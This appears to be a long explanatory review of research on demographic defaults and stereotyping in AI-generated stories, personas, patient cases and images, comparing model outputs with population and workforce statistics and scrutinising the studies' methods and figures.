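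Both names became less common over time, though not steadily. In the single prompts, the frequency of "Elena Vasquez" fell from 66% in Sonnet 4 to 6% in Sonnet 4.5, then rose to 30% in Opus 4.5. Brzozowski and Chung describe the decline as active suppression by the developer, but a change in the training data could have the same effect. The models may also have switched to another favourite, since Brzozowski and Chung mention in their appendix that "Priya" displaces "Elena" in later versions, though they give no frequencies.

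Other model families have different default names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about a single expert and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers about two experts. The most common name from GPT models was Elara Voss, which no version used in more than 23% of its answers about a single expert and which was not regularly paired with any other name.

Brzozowski and Chung also asked for groups of three. In 20% of these answers, Claude Opus 4 produced Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and a woman named Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo. To compare these surnames with others, the researchers classed Vasquez as Latino, Chen as East Asian and Okafor as Nigerian. Each of these answers looks diverse on its own, with two women and a man from three backgrounds, but they all contain the same three people.

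These characters are very different from the Sarahs and Johns of 2023, so the shortage of minority characters that Shieh and colleagues found may have shrunk or even reversed for this kind of request. However, the prompts also differed, and Brzozowski and Chung did not calculate the share of any gender or ethnic group.

#### Where the names turn up

Brzozowski and Chung then searched the web for the names. They found Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen on the team page of a Spanish-language site about volcanoes. Vasquez was also listed on the staff of a supposed therapy practice in Toronto whose portraits came from a stock photo library. Ready-made website templates use similar names in their sample testimonials, so a site's owner can publish them without using a language model. The searches for Claude's couple returned 515 pages, and 460 of them had both names in the title or description. This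 doesn't show how common the names are on the web, because the searches were for those names.

The researchers counted pages on ResearchGate, a site for sharing papers, that combined two of the models' default surnames, such as Vasquez and Thorne. For comparison, they also searched for combinations of six control surnames from similar backgrounds, such as Ramirez and Fletcher. Pages with the control combinations stayed between 2 and 11 a month from 2024 to 2026, while pages with the default combinations rose to 62 in April 2026.

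The 1,655 false records in the research repository Zenodo were found by searching for two journal titles, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*, so finding them didn't depend on any author's name. The records list publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but timestamps from DataCite, the agency that registers their identifiers, show that 99% of them date from March and April 2026.

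Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone used a Claude model to invent authors. Her 77 papers are less than 5% of the total, and the next most frequent author, Liam Chen, has 74, although that name is not a known default of any model tested. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the records.

### Default places

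Hamilton and Mimno's settings are types of place. Besides the lighthouses, "village" appeared in about 21% of their stories. A village can be in any country, so these counts can't show which countries the models choose most often.

In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) studied short prompts rather than stories. They calculated the probability that a model gives to each of 127 countries after 955 variations of phrases such as "I live in", and compared it with the country's share of English speakers. They counted a country as erased if its share of speakers was more than three times the probability the model gave it.

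GPT-2, a model from 2019, rated "I live in Canada" nine times as probable as "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Adjusted for the number of English speakers, the ratio was roughly 35 to one. Nigeria, Pakistan, Eswatini, Uganda and Madagascar fell below the threshold in every model tested, while 105 of the 127 countries did not fall below it in any. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

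The shift appears to come from the training data, since the models' predictions closely matched how often each country's name occurs there. The tested models were base models, so post-training can't have caused it.

The size of the shift depends on the reference distribution. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) illustrates the assumption that outputs should match the population of English speakers: if 10% of English speakers are Indian, then "I live in" should lead to "India" with a probability of 10%. But many people who speak English as a second language write mostly in another language, so even a perfect sample of English text would not meet this standard.

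In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". Through close reading and word counts, they found much the same plot across nationalities. The main character lives in or returns to a small town or village and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event.

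The national details were repetitive as well. Of the 50 American stories, 23 had titles beginning with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories were called "The Whispering Pines". The Norwegian heroines were usually named Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, although Freya is a very rare name in Norway today. The Palestinian stories almost always featured an olive tree. The stories combine national stereotypes with heavy repetition, since each country has its own small set of symbols and names, and the village setting is the same for nearly all of them.

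But the prompt supplied the nationality, so these stories can't show which country the model would choose by itself. Rettberg and Wigers also generated 50 stories without specifying a nationality, but they don't report where those take place.

Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, studied setting in 8,000 stories by four models. Each story continued the first sentence of an older English or German book. The researchers classified sentences by how characters experience the space around them, for example by moving through it or sensing its atmosphere, but didn't count countries or cities. About 47% of the opening sentences in GPT-4.1's English stories were classified as atmosphere, compared with 19% in the original books.

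Asking a model to name a place isn't a good substitute for counting the places in its stories. GPT-5.5 defaults to Valparaíso when asked for a random city, but that doesn't imply that its stories take place there.

### Which of these defaults are stereotypes

Only some of these studies can show that a default favours or stereotypes a group, because several of them didn't measure groups at all.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Demographic measurement |
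|---|---|---|
| Shieh and colleagues | Names, pronouns and roles in stories | Race, gender and sexual orientation |
| Kotek and colleagues | Pronouns for each job in stories about couples | Gender |
| Dimgba and colleagues | Gender and ethnicity stated in stories about work | Gender and ethnicity |
| Schwöbel and colleagues | Probabilities of countries | Country of residence |
| Rettberg and Wigers | Words, titles and plots | None (the prompt set the nationality) |
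| Rohrbacher and colleagues | Types of narrative space | None |
| Hamilton and Mimno | Names, professions and settings | None |
| Brzozowski and Chung | Names | None |
| Mozo Quesada and colleagues | Names | None |

Elias the lighthouse keeper is a clear case of concentration, but he doesn't fit an obvious demographic stereotype. Few people associate the name or the job with a particular ethnic group, and there is hardly a workforce to compare him with because nearly all lighthouses are now automated. A gender stereotype is possible, since most lighthouse keepers have been men. Testing for one would require counting the men and women among all generated keepers, including Claude's, who have other names.

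The example of Juan, the struggling student, shows both concentration and stereotyping. The models drew on very few Latino names and used them overwhelmingly for the student who needs help. There are no official statistics on how often students named Juan are mentors, but a gap of 2,213 to 12 is far too large to reflect any plausible difference between real students.

Marcus Chen the software developer is harder to classify. Brzozowski and Chung found the name online attached to a volcano expert and a therapist, among other roles, and the most frequent name for an unspecified protagonist in Voss's test was Mara Chen. This suggests that Chen is one of Claude's general-purpose surnames. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 used "Marcus Chen" for all of Voss's developers and in only 3 of the 30 pairs in the later study. This suggests a link with the job, although the difference in wording could also explain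 it.

To separate these explanations, a study would need to use the same prompt wording for many occupations. If characters with East Asian surnames were equally common among developers, plumbers and teachers, Chen would be a frequent default that shifts the overall share of Asian characters. If they were more common among developers than among plumbers, by a wider margin than in the real workforce, the name would be part of a stereotype that the model exaggerates.

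## Generated workers, patients and personas compared with population statistics

Van der Linden and colleagues used the same wording for all 41 occupations in their persona audit, so their results can show whether a default is specific to one job or general to the model. Each prompt read "Generate a profile for:", followed by a job title and "in the United States". They didn't ask the model for balance or realism.

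GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each generated 10,000 profiles per job, and DeepSeek V3.1 generated 1,000. That comes to about 1.27 million, although the paper gives the total as over 1.5 million. The comparison workforce figures are from 2023.

### One gender per job

Each model usually gave a job only one gender, and in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model it favoured the gender that is the minority among real workers. Compared with their real shares of the workforce, women gained most among engineers, software developers, authors and biologists, and men gained most among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. The reversals therefore favour women in professional jobs and leave the stereotype of manual work as male in place.

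In jobs where a model produced both women and men, it typically gave them the same salary, whereas official figures show men earning about $7,000 more in the median job. The models ranked jobs by salary fairly accurately, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.80, but they greatly overstated chief executives' pay. GPT-4's median was 132% above the official figure, and Gemini's was 1,425% above.

### Why two measures disagree about women

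Averaged over all 41 jobs, women's share of the personas was slightly above their share of the workforce. In the regression that combines the four models, women's share was 6.1 percentage points below their workforce share, but that estimate applies only to the median job, where women are 36% of real workers.

The regression's S-shaped curve is so steep there that the result depends heavily on the point chosen. According to the published coefficients, the curve crosses from too few women to too many at about 39%. At 45%, the researchers would have reported a surplus of more than 13 points.

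The combined result also conflicts with the individual models' results, three of which show a surplus. The table compares the published estimates with those implied by the simpler regression in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Published shift for women | Shift implied by the simpler regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 points | +10.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | +10.3 |
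| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | +1.4 |

The published estimates come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to jobs that distort the fit. These probably include male-dominated jobs that a model fills with women, so the regression may give less weight to the same reversals that raise the average. That would explain why Gemini, whose software developers were mostly women, has a deficit in one column and a small surplus in the other.

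With only 41 jobs, the estimates in both columns are imprecise. In the simpler regression, the 95% interval runs from −9 to +13 points for Gemini and from about zero to +22 for GPT-4. The intervals for the other two models also include zero. The audit is good evidence that models put women in particular jobs, but weak evidence of a general shift towards women.

The evidence for exaggeration is stronger. If a model matched the workforce exactly, each additional percentage point of women in the workforce would go with one more point in the model's output. At the steepest part of each curve, the increase is 2.9 points for DeepSeek, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.4 for Mistral. Gemini's increase is 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error of one. These figures also come from the simpler regression.

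### Race and ethnicity

Racial makeup varied more between models. In a typical job, Gemini's personas came from several ethnic groups but were still less varied than the real workforce. Nearly all of its housekeepers, however, were Hispanic. The table gives the published shift for each group, in percentage points, at that group's median share across the 41 jobs.

| Model | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
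|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −23.7 | +4.7 | −10.9 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −17.7 | −0.5 | −10.6 | −3.7 |
| Mistral-medium | −34.6 | +12.5 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −44.3 | +6.8 | −10.8 | +12.6 |

The shortage of Black workers is the most consistent result. They hold about 11% of positions in the median job, so a drop of 11 percentage points removes nearly all of them. The shortage of White workers is larger in percentage points, but White people still make up 34% (Gemini) to 61% (DeepSeek) of the personas in the median job, according to the fitted curves.

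The exaggeration for Asian workers appears in all four models and is strongest in DeepSeek and Mistral. The same pattern appears for Hispanic workers in every model except Mistral, which spreads them across jobs more evenly than they are in the actual workforce.

The paper classifies the pattern for Black workers as "stereotype reduction" because their generated share hardly rises with their real share over most of the range. This label is misleading for GPT-4, which has not reduced a stereotype, since it shows Black people mainly as security guards and bus drivers. Van der Linden and colleagues name these two jobs as exceptions to the near-absence of Black workers in GPT-4's output. The generated share stays close to zero until Black workers make up roughly a quarter of a job's real workforce, then climbs past 50% when they make up about 31%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics,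 Black people were 36.1% of security guards and 32.5% of transit and intercity bus drivers in 2023, both above that level.

In some jobs, almost all the generated workers belonged to one group. The table shows the audit's largest reported gaps alongside the official shares for the closest matching job.

| Job | Model | Group | Share of workforce | Approximate share of personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
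| Housekeeper | all four | Hispanic | 52% | 100% |
| Customer service representative | DeepSeek | Hispanic | 20% | 100% |
| Chef | DeepSeek | Hispanic | 21% | 100% |
| Nurse | Mistral | Hispanic | 9% | 99% |
| Nurse practitioner | Mistral | Hispanic | 6% | 98% |
| Biologist | Mistral | Asian | 10% | 97% |
| Librarian | DeepSeek | Asian | 6% | 88% |

The majority group among real housekeepers accounts for all of the generated ones, which is what sharpening would produce. The defaults for nurses and librarians are also highly concentrated, but they don't exaggerate any difference in the workforce, so sharpening doesn't explain them. Mistral's default nurse is Hispanic, but Hispanic people are only 8.9% of registered nurses, compared with 18.8% of all American workers. DeepSeek's default librarian is Asian, but Asian people are 5.5% of librarians, compared with 6.9% of all workers.

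### Counting Hispanic workers twice

Part of the shortage of White people arises because the models' labels don't match the official categories. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity*, most official tables count Hispanic people in the race groups and also list them separately, but the models almost always gave each person a single label. The prompt asked for an "ethnicity", which may have encouraged this.

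In 2023, White people were 76.5% of employed Americans and Hispanic people were 18.8%. The two groups overlap. Because 89% of the Hispanic labour force was White, an estimated 17% of employed Americans were both Hispanic and White (0.188 × 0.89). A model that matched the national workforce perfectly but labelled them only as "Hispanic" would appear to under-represent White workers by about 17 percentage points.

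The overlap may be somewhat smaller in the audit's 41 jobs. The average gaps for the four groups add up to −11 points, so if nearly every persona has exactly one of the four labels, the workforce shares used for comparison must add up to about 111%. White, Black and Asian workers together make up 96% of the national workforce. If that also holds in these jobs, Hispanic workers are the remaining 15%, and 89% of that gives an overlap of 13 points.

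White workers make up about 79% of workers in the median job, but only about 62% to 66% if Hispanic workers are counted separately. That difference of 13 to 17 points could explain roughly half of the average 31-point shortfall of White workers among the generated workers, leaving 14 to 18 points unexplained. The correction matters most for DeepSeek, whose 61% White share is close to the adjusted range. Gemini's 34% is still far below it.

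The results for the other groups hardly change. The official Hispanic figure already includes Hispanic people of every race, so double counting can't explain the surplus of Hispanic personas. Only 5% of the Hispanic labour force is Black and 1% is Asian, so the overlap explains at most about one percentage point of the nine-point shortfall for Black workers.

Official statistics list 74.0% of housekeepers as White and 51.9% as Hispanic. If the 89% figure also holds for this job, about 46% of housekeepers are both, and about 28% are White and not Hispanic. Most of the apparent shortage of White housekeepers among the generated workers would then be due to counting, but the 48-point surplus of Hispanic housekeepers is real.

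#### The missing multiracial workers

Van der Linden and colleagues also report that the share of personas with more than one racial or ethnic label was 10 to 40 percentage points below the official figures. Double counting explains nearly all of this gap. They estimated the real share by adding the White, Black, Asian and Hispanic percentages for each job and subtracting 100. For cooks, the official shares are 69.1%, 17.2%, 7.0% and 39.6%, which would make 33% of cooks "multi-race".

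Their appendix attributes this figure mostly to Hispanic workers who also report a race. The official definitions imply that the excess over 100% consists entirely of Hispanic people whom the tables also count under a single race, because people who report two or more races have their own category and don't count towards the White, Black or Asian totals.

People of more than one race made up about 2% of the American labour force in 2023. The models may still produce too few of them, but the shortfall can't be much more than two percentage points. A fairer audit would ask whether each persona is Hispanic and then ask their race separately, as the official survey does.

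### Why 2023 models seemed to favour White characters

The stories that Shieh and colleagues collected in 2023 pointed the other way, with White characters making up 71% to 84% of the total.

Part of the contrast comes from comparing the outputs with different population statistics. Dividing those shares by 1.34, the typical ratio to the census in stories about work, gives a census share of 53% to 63%, which is possible only if the researchers counted Hispanic people separately. Compared with the 76.5% in the labour statistics, the same stories would have about the right share of White characters. But the different statistics don't explain why White people make up at least 71% of one set of output and 34% to 61% of the other.

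Differences between model generations can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because both tested GPT-4. Shieh and colleagues tested it through ChatGPT in 2023, and White characters made up at least 71% of its stories. In the persona audit, its fitted White share for the median job was 55%. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 between the studies, so a difference in version could still have contributed.

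The two studies also used different prompts. One had the model write a short story and estimated race from first names, so a Hispanic character called Sarah would count mostly as White. The other had the model state an ethnicity. Sharpening can favour one group when the model chooses a name and another when it chooses a group, as the earlier calculation with names showed. Asking for ethnicity might also lead the model to vary it.

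Developers may also have trained their models to depict more people from minority groups. AI output can overrepresent these groups, as when Google's Gemini image generator depicted Nazi soldiers as people of colour in 2024. But general diversity training should have increased the number of Black workers too, whereas all four models almost eliminated them from typical jobs. The shortage also appears in models from companies in the United States, China and France, so one company's policy is unlikely to be the cause. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that similar training data is responsible, but they didn't test this.

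The different prompts and ways of measuring race are the most likely main cause, because they can account for a difference within GPT-4. To test this, researchers could give both prompts to the same version of a model and classify all the characters in the same way. They would need current models, since developers have retired some of the versions in the audit.

### Invented patients

Some diseases are more common in certain demographic groups. Zack and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2024 that GPT-4 exaggerated these differences when it invented patients. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among Black Americans than White Americans, but nearly all the patients GPT-4 invented with the disease were Black. GPT-4 generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B.

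As with the housekeepers, GPT-4 exaggerated a real difference into a near-certainty. The consequences could be more serious in medicine, where a student who practises on hundreds of such cases might be slower to recognise sarcoidosis in a White patient. The study describes a model from 2023, so it isn't evidence about current ones.

### When the user supplies the demographics

A user can avoid many of these defaults by specifying each person's gender, age and ethnicity. The model still fills in the other details, and these can vary just as little.

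In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025), four language models from 2024 wrote profiles, including politics and religion, of people whose gender, race or age the prompt stated or implied through a name. When the prompt implied gender through a name, GPT-4o mini made 499 of 500 men and all 500 women liberal. About 26% of real American men describe themselves as liberal, a figure inferred from the paper's statistics. Because the model gave nearly every group the same politics, its profiles had very little political variety and were much more liberal than the population, but they didn't exaggerate the differences between men and women.

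Command R+, by contrast, exaggerated political differences between races. When the prompt stated the person's race, it made 60% of White people conservative, compared with 16% of Hispanic people, 2% of Asian people and no Black people. Age had a similar effect on several models. Llama 3.1 70B made all 50 baby boomers conservative and nearly everyone else liberal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 90% of boomers conservative. Most of these figures come from only 50 profiles each, but the differences are far larger than the margin of error.

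Some of the religious results probably depend on which names the researchers chose. GPT-4o mini made 80% of the profiles Jewish and 4% Christian when the names were meant to suggest a White person, and 46% Muslim when they were meant to suggest a Black person. A name can suggest a religion as well as a race, so these numbers don't show how the model portrays White or Black Americans in general.

#### Less variety within minority groups

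Even if a set of personas has the right number of people from each group, the members of a group may all be alike. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared personas with real people's descriptions of themselves. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day." GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V2.5 then answered the same questions as fictional counterparts of these people. The prompts gave between one and six facts about each person, from race alone to race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

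To measure variety, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance between texts from the same group. The table gives their results for prompts that stated only race.

| Group | People | Models | Share of human variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.917 | 1.684 | 88% |
| Black | 1.878 | 1.388 | 74% |
| Hispanic | 1.974 | 1.190 | 60% |
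| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 | 60% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.905 | 1.101 | 58% |

The scores must be on a different scale from the one the paper describes. The paper's formula is a plain average of one minus the cosine similarity, and this average can't go much above 1 for groups of more than 20 texts. If the researchers scaled every score the same way, the comparisons between groups still hold.

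Some loss of variety is inevitable in this test because every Asian persona came from the same brief description, while the Asian participants were 26 different people. But the White personas' prompts were just as brief, so this can't explain why they lost so much less variety. When the prompts included the full profile, variety across all personas rose from 1.621 to 1.713, still below the 1.910 for people. The main paper doesn't report whether the gap between groups also shrank.

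The personas' vocabulary may explain why the minority ones were so alike. Compared with White personas, Hispanic personas were much more likely to mention "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage", Asian personas "immigrant" and "kimchi", and Black personas "Atlanta", "jazz" and "resilience". Participants of every race more often wrote about work, family and what they liked. White personas also had typical words, including "hiking" and "midwest", but fewer that referred to ethnicity.

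The personas were also more positive in tone than the participants. An automated measure of sentiment, scored from −1 to 1, averaged 0.81 for the Hispanic personas and 0.48 for the Hispanic participants. A check for negative language would therefore miss the stereotyping.

#### More detailed personas

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer descriptions make characters more distinct. They created 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, including country, politics, hobbies and appearance, by combining attributes at random and removing inconsistent profiles. Responding as each persona, eight models answered a 44-question personality test and 131 moral questions, and wrote introductions. For comparison, the researchers had personality answers from 2,058 real people.

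Three of their measures describe different ways a population can be too narrow. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one persona with similar answers. Complexity estimates how many independent ways the answers vary, so it is low if a few answers are enough to predict the rest. The third measure, the reciprocal of Simpson's index, is the effective number of answer options used, out of five. The table gives results for the people and five of the models.

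| Source of personality answers | Coverage | Complexity | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. Qwen3-4B's answers were close to those of 80% of the real people, but they varied in only about half as many ways. MiniMax-M2-Her gave the most complex answers, but they resembled almost no real person's. It also followed its assigned personality traits least closely, so much of its variety may be noise.

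Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and complexity only slowly, and both stayed far below human levels.

The comparison with people isn't perfectly fair, because randomly combined attributes don't describe the same population as the 2,058 participants. However, the researchers also gave Qwen3-32B the participants' own profiles. In a two-dimensional map of the answers, the participants' answers were spread evenly, while the model's answers formed separate clusters.

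Models that followed their instructions closely tended to produce caricatures. Each profile set every personality trait to low, neutral or high. In Qwen3-32B, personas set to high on a trait differed from those set to low by 13.7 standard deviations on average. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists consider a difference of 2 "huge", but that standard is too strict for groups defined by the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top third of people differ from the bottom third by about 4.1 within-group standard deviations, less than a third of Qwen3-32B's gap.

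On the moral questions, the models' answers often didn't reflect differences between personas that should have mattered. A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 questions. The study had no human answers to these questions, so it can't show how much ideology should have mattered, but real liberals and conservatives seem unlikely to agree that closely.

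Training models specifically to play personas reduced their coverage on the personality test but made their answers to the moral questions more varied. The abstract's conclusion that this training makes the narrowing worse therefore fits only the first result. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on characters from literature, and from 0.64 in Qwen3-32B to 0.38 in HER-32B, a role-play model built from it. On the moral questions, the effective number of options rose from 2.99 to 4.27 when Llama was trained this way, and from 1.83 in Qwen3-32B to 3.21 in HER-32B.

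## Generated images compared with training data and with the workforce

Van der Linden and colleagues could compare their personas with the workforce but not with the models' training data, so the cause of any skew remains uncertain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 16% of American engineers are women. Suppose two image generators both show women in 5% of their pictures of engineers. One was trained on photographs in which 16% of the engineers were women and reduced that share, while the other was trained on photographs in which only 5% were women and reproduced it exactly. An auditor counting women in the output could not tell the two apart, even by generating more images.

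The first generator needs a different training or sampling method, while the second needs different training data. To tell them apart, researchers have to know what was in the training data or change one part of the process while keeping the rest fixed.

### Generators trained on a known set of faces

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, trained several GANs on 17,245 photographs of professors at leading American engineering schools, including DCGAN, the design practitioners used most, and ProGAN, a newer design known for suffering less from mode collapse. Annotators judged whether each face had mostly masculine or feminine features and whether the skin was white. The researchers also had Microsoft's face-analysis software estimate gender in 5,000 images from each source.

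| Source | Feminine faces (annotators) | Non-white faces (annotators) | Women (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 20% | 24% | 16.5% |
| ProGAN | no significant change | 11.3% | about 15% |
| DCGAN | 6.7% | 1.3% | 11.8% |

According to the annotators, the share of feminine faces fell by two-thirds from the training data to DCGAN's output, but according to the software it fell by less than a third. The annotators' figures are based on few images. They judged 150 faces from each GAN, and the published p-values for DCGAN fit a comparison with only 50 original photographs, of which 10 showed feminine faces and 12 showed non-white faces. With 50 photographs, the drop in non-white faces for ProGAN has a p-value of about 0.014, not the 0.001 in the paper. DCGAN produced almost no non-white faces, and that drop is too large to be chance.

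DCGAN may have generated some of the missing faces but drawn them badly. Annotators agreed less often about its feminine and non-white faces than about its masculine and white ones, and a blurry image of a woman isn't counted as one if most annotators don't recognise her as a woman.

Maluleke and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a later GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA. Without truncation, it kept the balance between Black and White faces in the Flickr photographs, as described earlier, and in three training sets of 12,000 faces. These sets were 20%, 50% and 80% Black and the rest White, and annotators labelled 1,000 generated faces for each.

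The size of the minority can't explain the disagreement, because Black faces made up only 20% of one training set and kept that share in the generated images. The design of the GAN probably explains part of it, since ProGAN lost fewer minority faces than DCGAN when both were trained on the same photographs of professors. Length of training may also matter. Jain and colleagues trained for 50 passes through their photographs, about 860,000 image presentations, while Maluleke and colleagues used 25 million.

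The second test was also narrower, because Maluleke and colleagues left out faces that annotators labelled as neither Black nor White. A loss of Asian faces from the Flickr model would therefore not have shown up. Training both designs on the same faces for the same time would settle how much each difference contributes, but neither study did this. Together, the studies show that a GAN can enlarge a skew in its data but does not always do so.

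Even when a generator produces images with the right racial balance, people can skew that balance by selecting the best ones. Maluleke and colleagues showed annotators pairs of real photographs, one of a Black person and one of a White person, and asked which was more likely to be fake. Annotators judged the White face more realistic in 55.2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected without bias. The researchers couldn't tell whether the annotators or the quality of the photographs caused the difference. Either way, filtering generated faces by such ratings will tend to remove more Black faces than White ones.

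*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that the discriminator in StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, had biases that did not simply mirror the imbalances in the training photographs. Its scores correlated strongly with an image's colour and brightness.

Diffusion models, which have mostly replaced GANs, seem to reproduce the gender shares in their training data well when used without text prompts or guidance. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on more than 200,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. They ran the same classifier on 10,000 generated faces and on real faces held out of training. The frequencies of clear-cut attributes, such as being male or wearing glasses, differed between the two sets by only 0.71 percentage points on average.

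For attributes that vary by degree, such as "young" and "smiling", the average difference was at least 3.25 points. Many faces lie close to the classifier's boundary between young and not young, so a slight change in the generated faces changes how many of them are classified as young. BigGAN, a GAN with similar image quality, had clearly larger differences than the best diffusion model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest mode collapse as a possible reason.

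### Captions and apparent amplification

Text-to-image models learn from pictures with captions, which makes the comparison with training data harder. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LAION, the public collection of web images that it learned from. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job. They then generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Their measure of amplification is:

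A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, the percentages are 25 and 40 points away from 50%, so the result is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points. The researchers excluded occupations in which the majority gender had reversed, so the average doesn't cover reversals like those in the persona audit.

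Much of this amplification came from comparing prompts that don't mention gender with training captions that often do. Captions mention gender more often when the person's gender is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics specified gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose 20 out of 100 photographed mechanics are women. Removing every caption that mentions gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so only about 10% of the remaining mechanics are women. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so a model that had learned the captions perfectly would produce about 10% women and would seem to have halved their share.

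Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were more like the prompts.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

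About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the problem because many of those captions specify a gender, and the generated images nearly always matched it. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but more than chance would produce.

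The amplification left after both adjustments depends on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which could be chance, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Guidance may account for some of it. The result also depends on which training images are used for comparison. Seshadri and colleagues note that an earlier study by Friedrich and colleagues, which selected training images by how well they matched the prompt, did find amplification.

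Even with this explanation, users who type "mechanic" still get a smaller proportion of women than appears in photographs of mechanics. The gap arises because people who write captions tend to mention gender when it surprises them, and the model accurately reproduces that pattern. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts, which would make no sense if the model had simply collapsed.

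Roos and colleagues avoided the caption problem by changing only a trained model's settings. On small datasets with a known skew, low guidance reduced the skew and high guidance increased it. They also prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using different numbers of denoising steps. More steps raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Image quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing. Whether a model amplifies the skew in its training data therefore depends on its settings.

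### Audits against workforce statistics

Most audits of image models compare the generated images with the workforce instead. An influential early one, Bianchi and colleagues' *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, first appeared in 2022. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), it found that ordinary prompts for occupations and traits produced images that amplified existing gender and racial disparities. Roos and colleagues use this audit to illustrate that a comparison with real-world statistics cannot show whether a model enlarged the bias in its training data or merely reproduced it. The same limit applies to every audit below.

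Girrbach and colleagues carried out a much larger study in 2025. Their prompts included 575 occupations, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports the share of women for 365 of them. Women are the majority in 178 of these jobs, and men make up at least half of the workers in the other 187. The table shows the share of jobs in each group for which each model exaggerated the majority, recalculated from the published figures.

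| Model | Male majority enlarged | Female majority enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

A pure shift towards men would enlarge male majorities and shrink female ones, whereas pure exaggeration would enlarge both. The Flux models are closer to exaggeration, with some shift towards men, and the two Medium versions of Stable Diffusion are closer to a shift. The paper's text says that Stable Diffusion models more often shrank than enlarged female majorities, but its figures show that 3.5 Large enlarged them slightly more often.

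These counts record only the direction of a change, so a job that goes from 90% women to 85% counts the same as one that goes from 90% to 10%. The counts also don't show some reversals. About 40% of American dentists are women, but in images from three of the five models, at least 70% of the dentists were women.

Girrbach and colleagues ran Flux-Schnell with guidance turned off, and it still enlarged majorities more often than any other model. Guidance during generation therefore can't be the only reason majorities grow. However, the developers trained Flux-Schnell to imitate a larger model in fewer steps, which may have built the effect of guidance into its weights.

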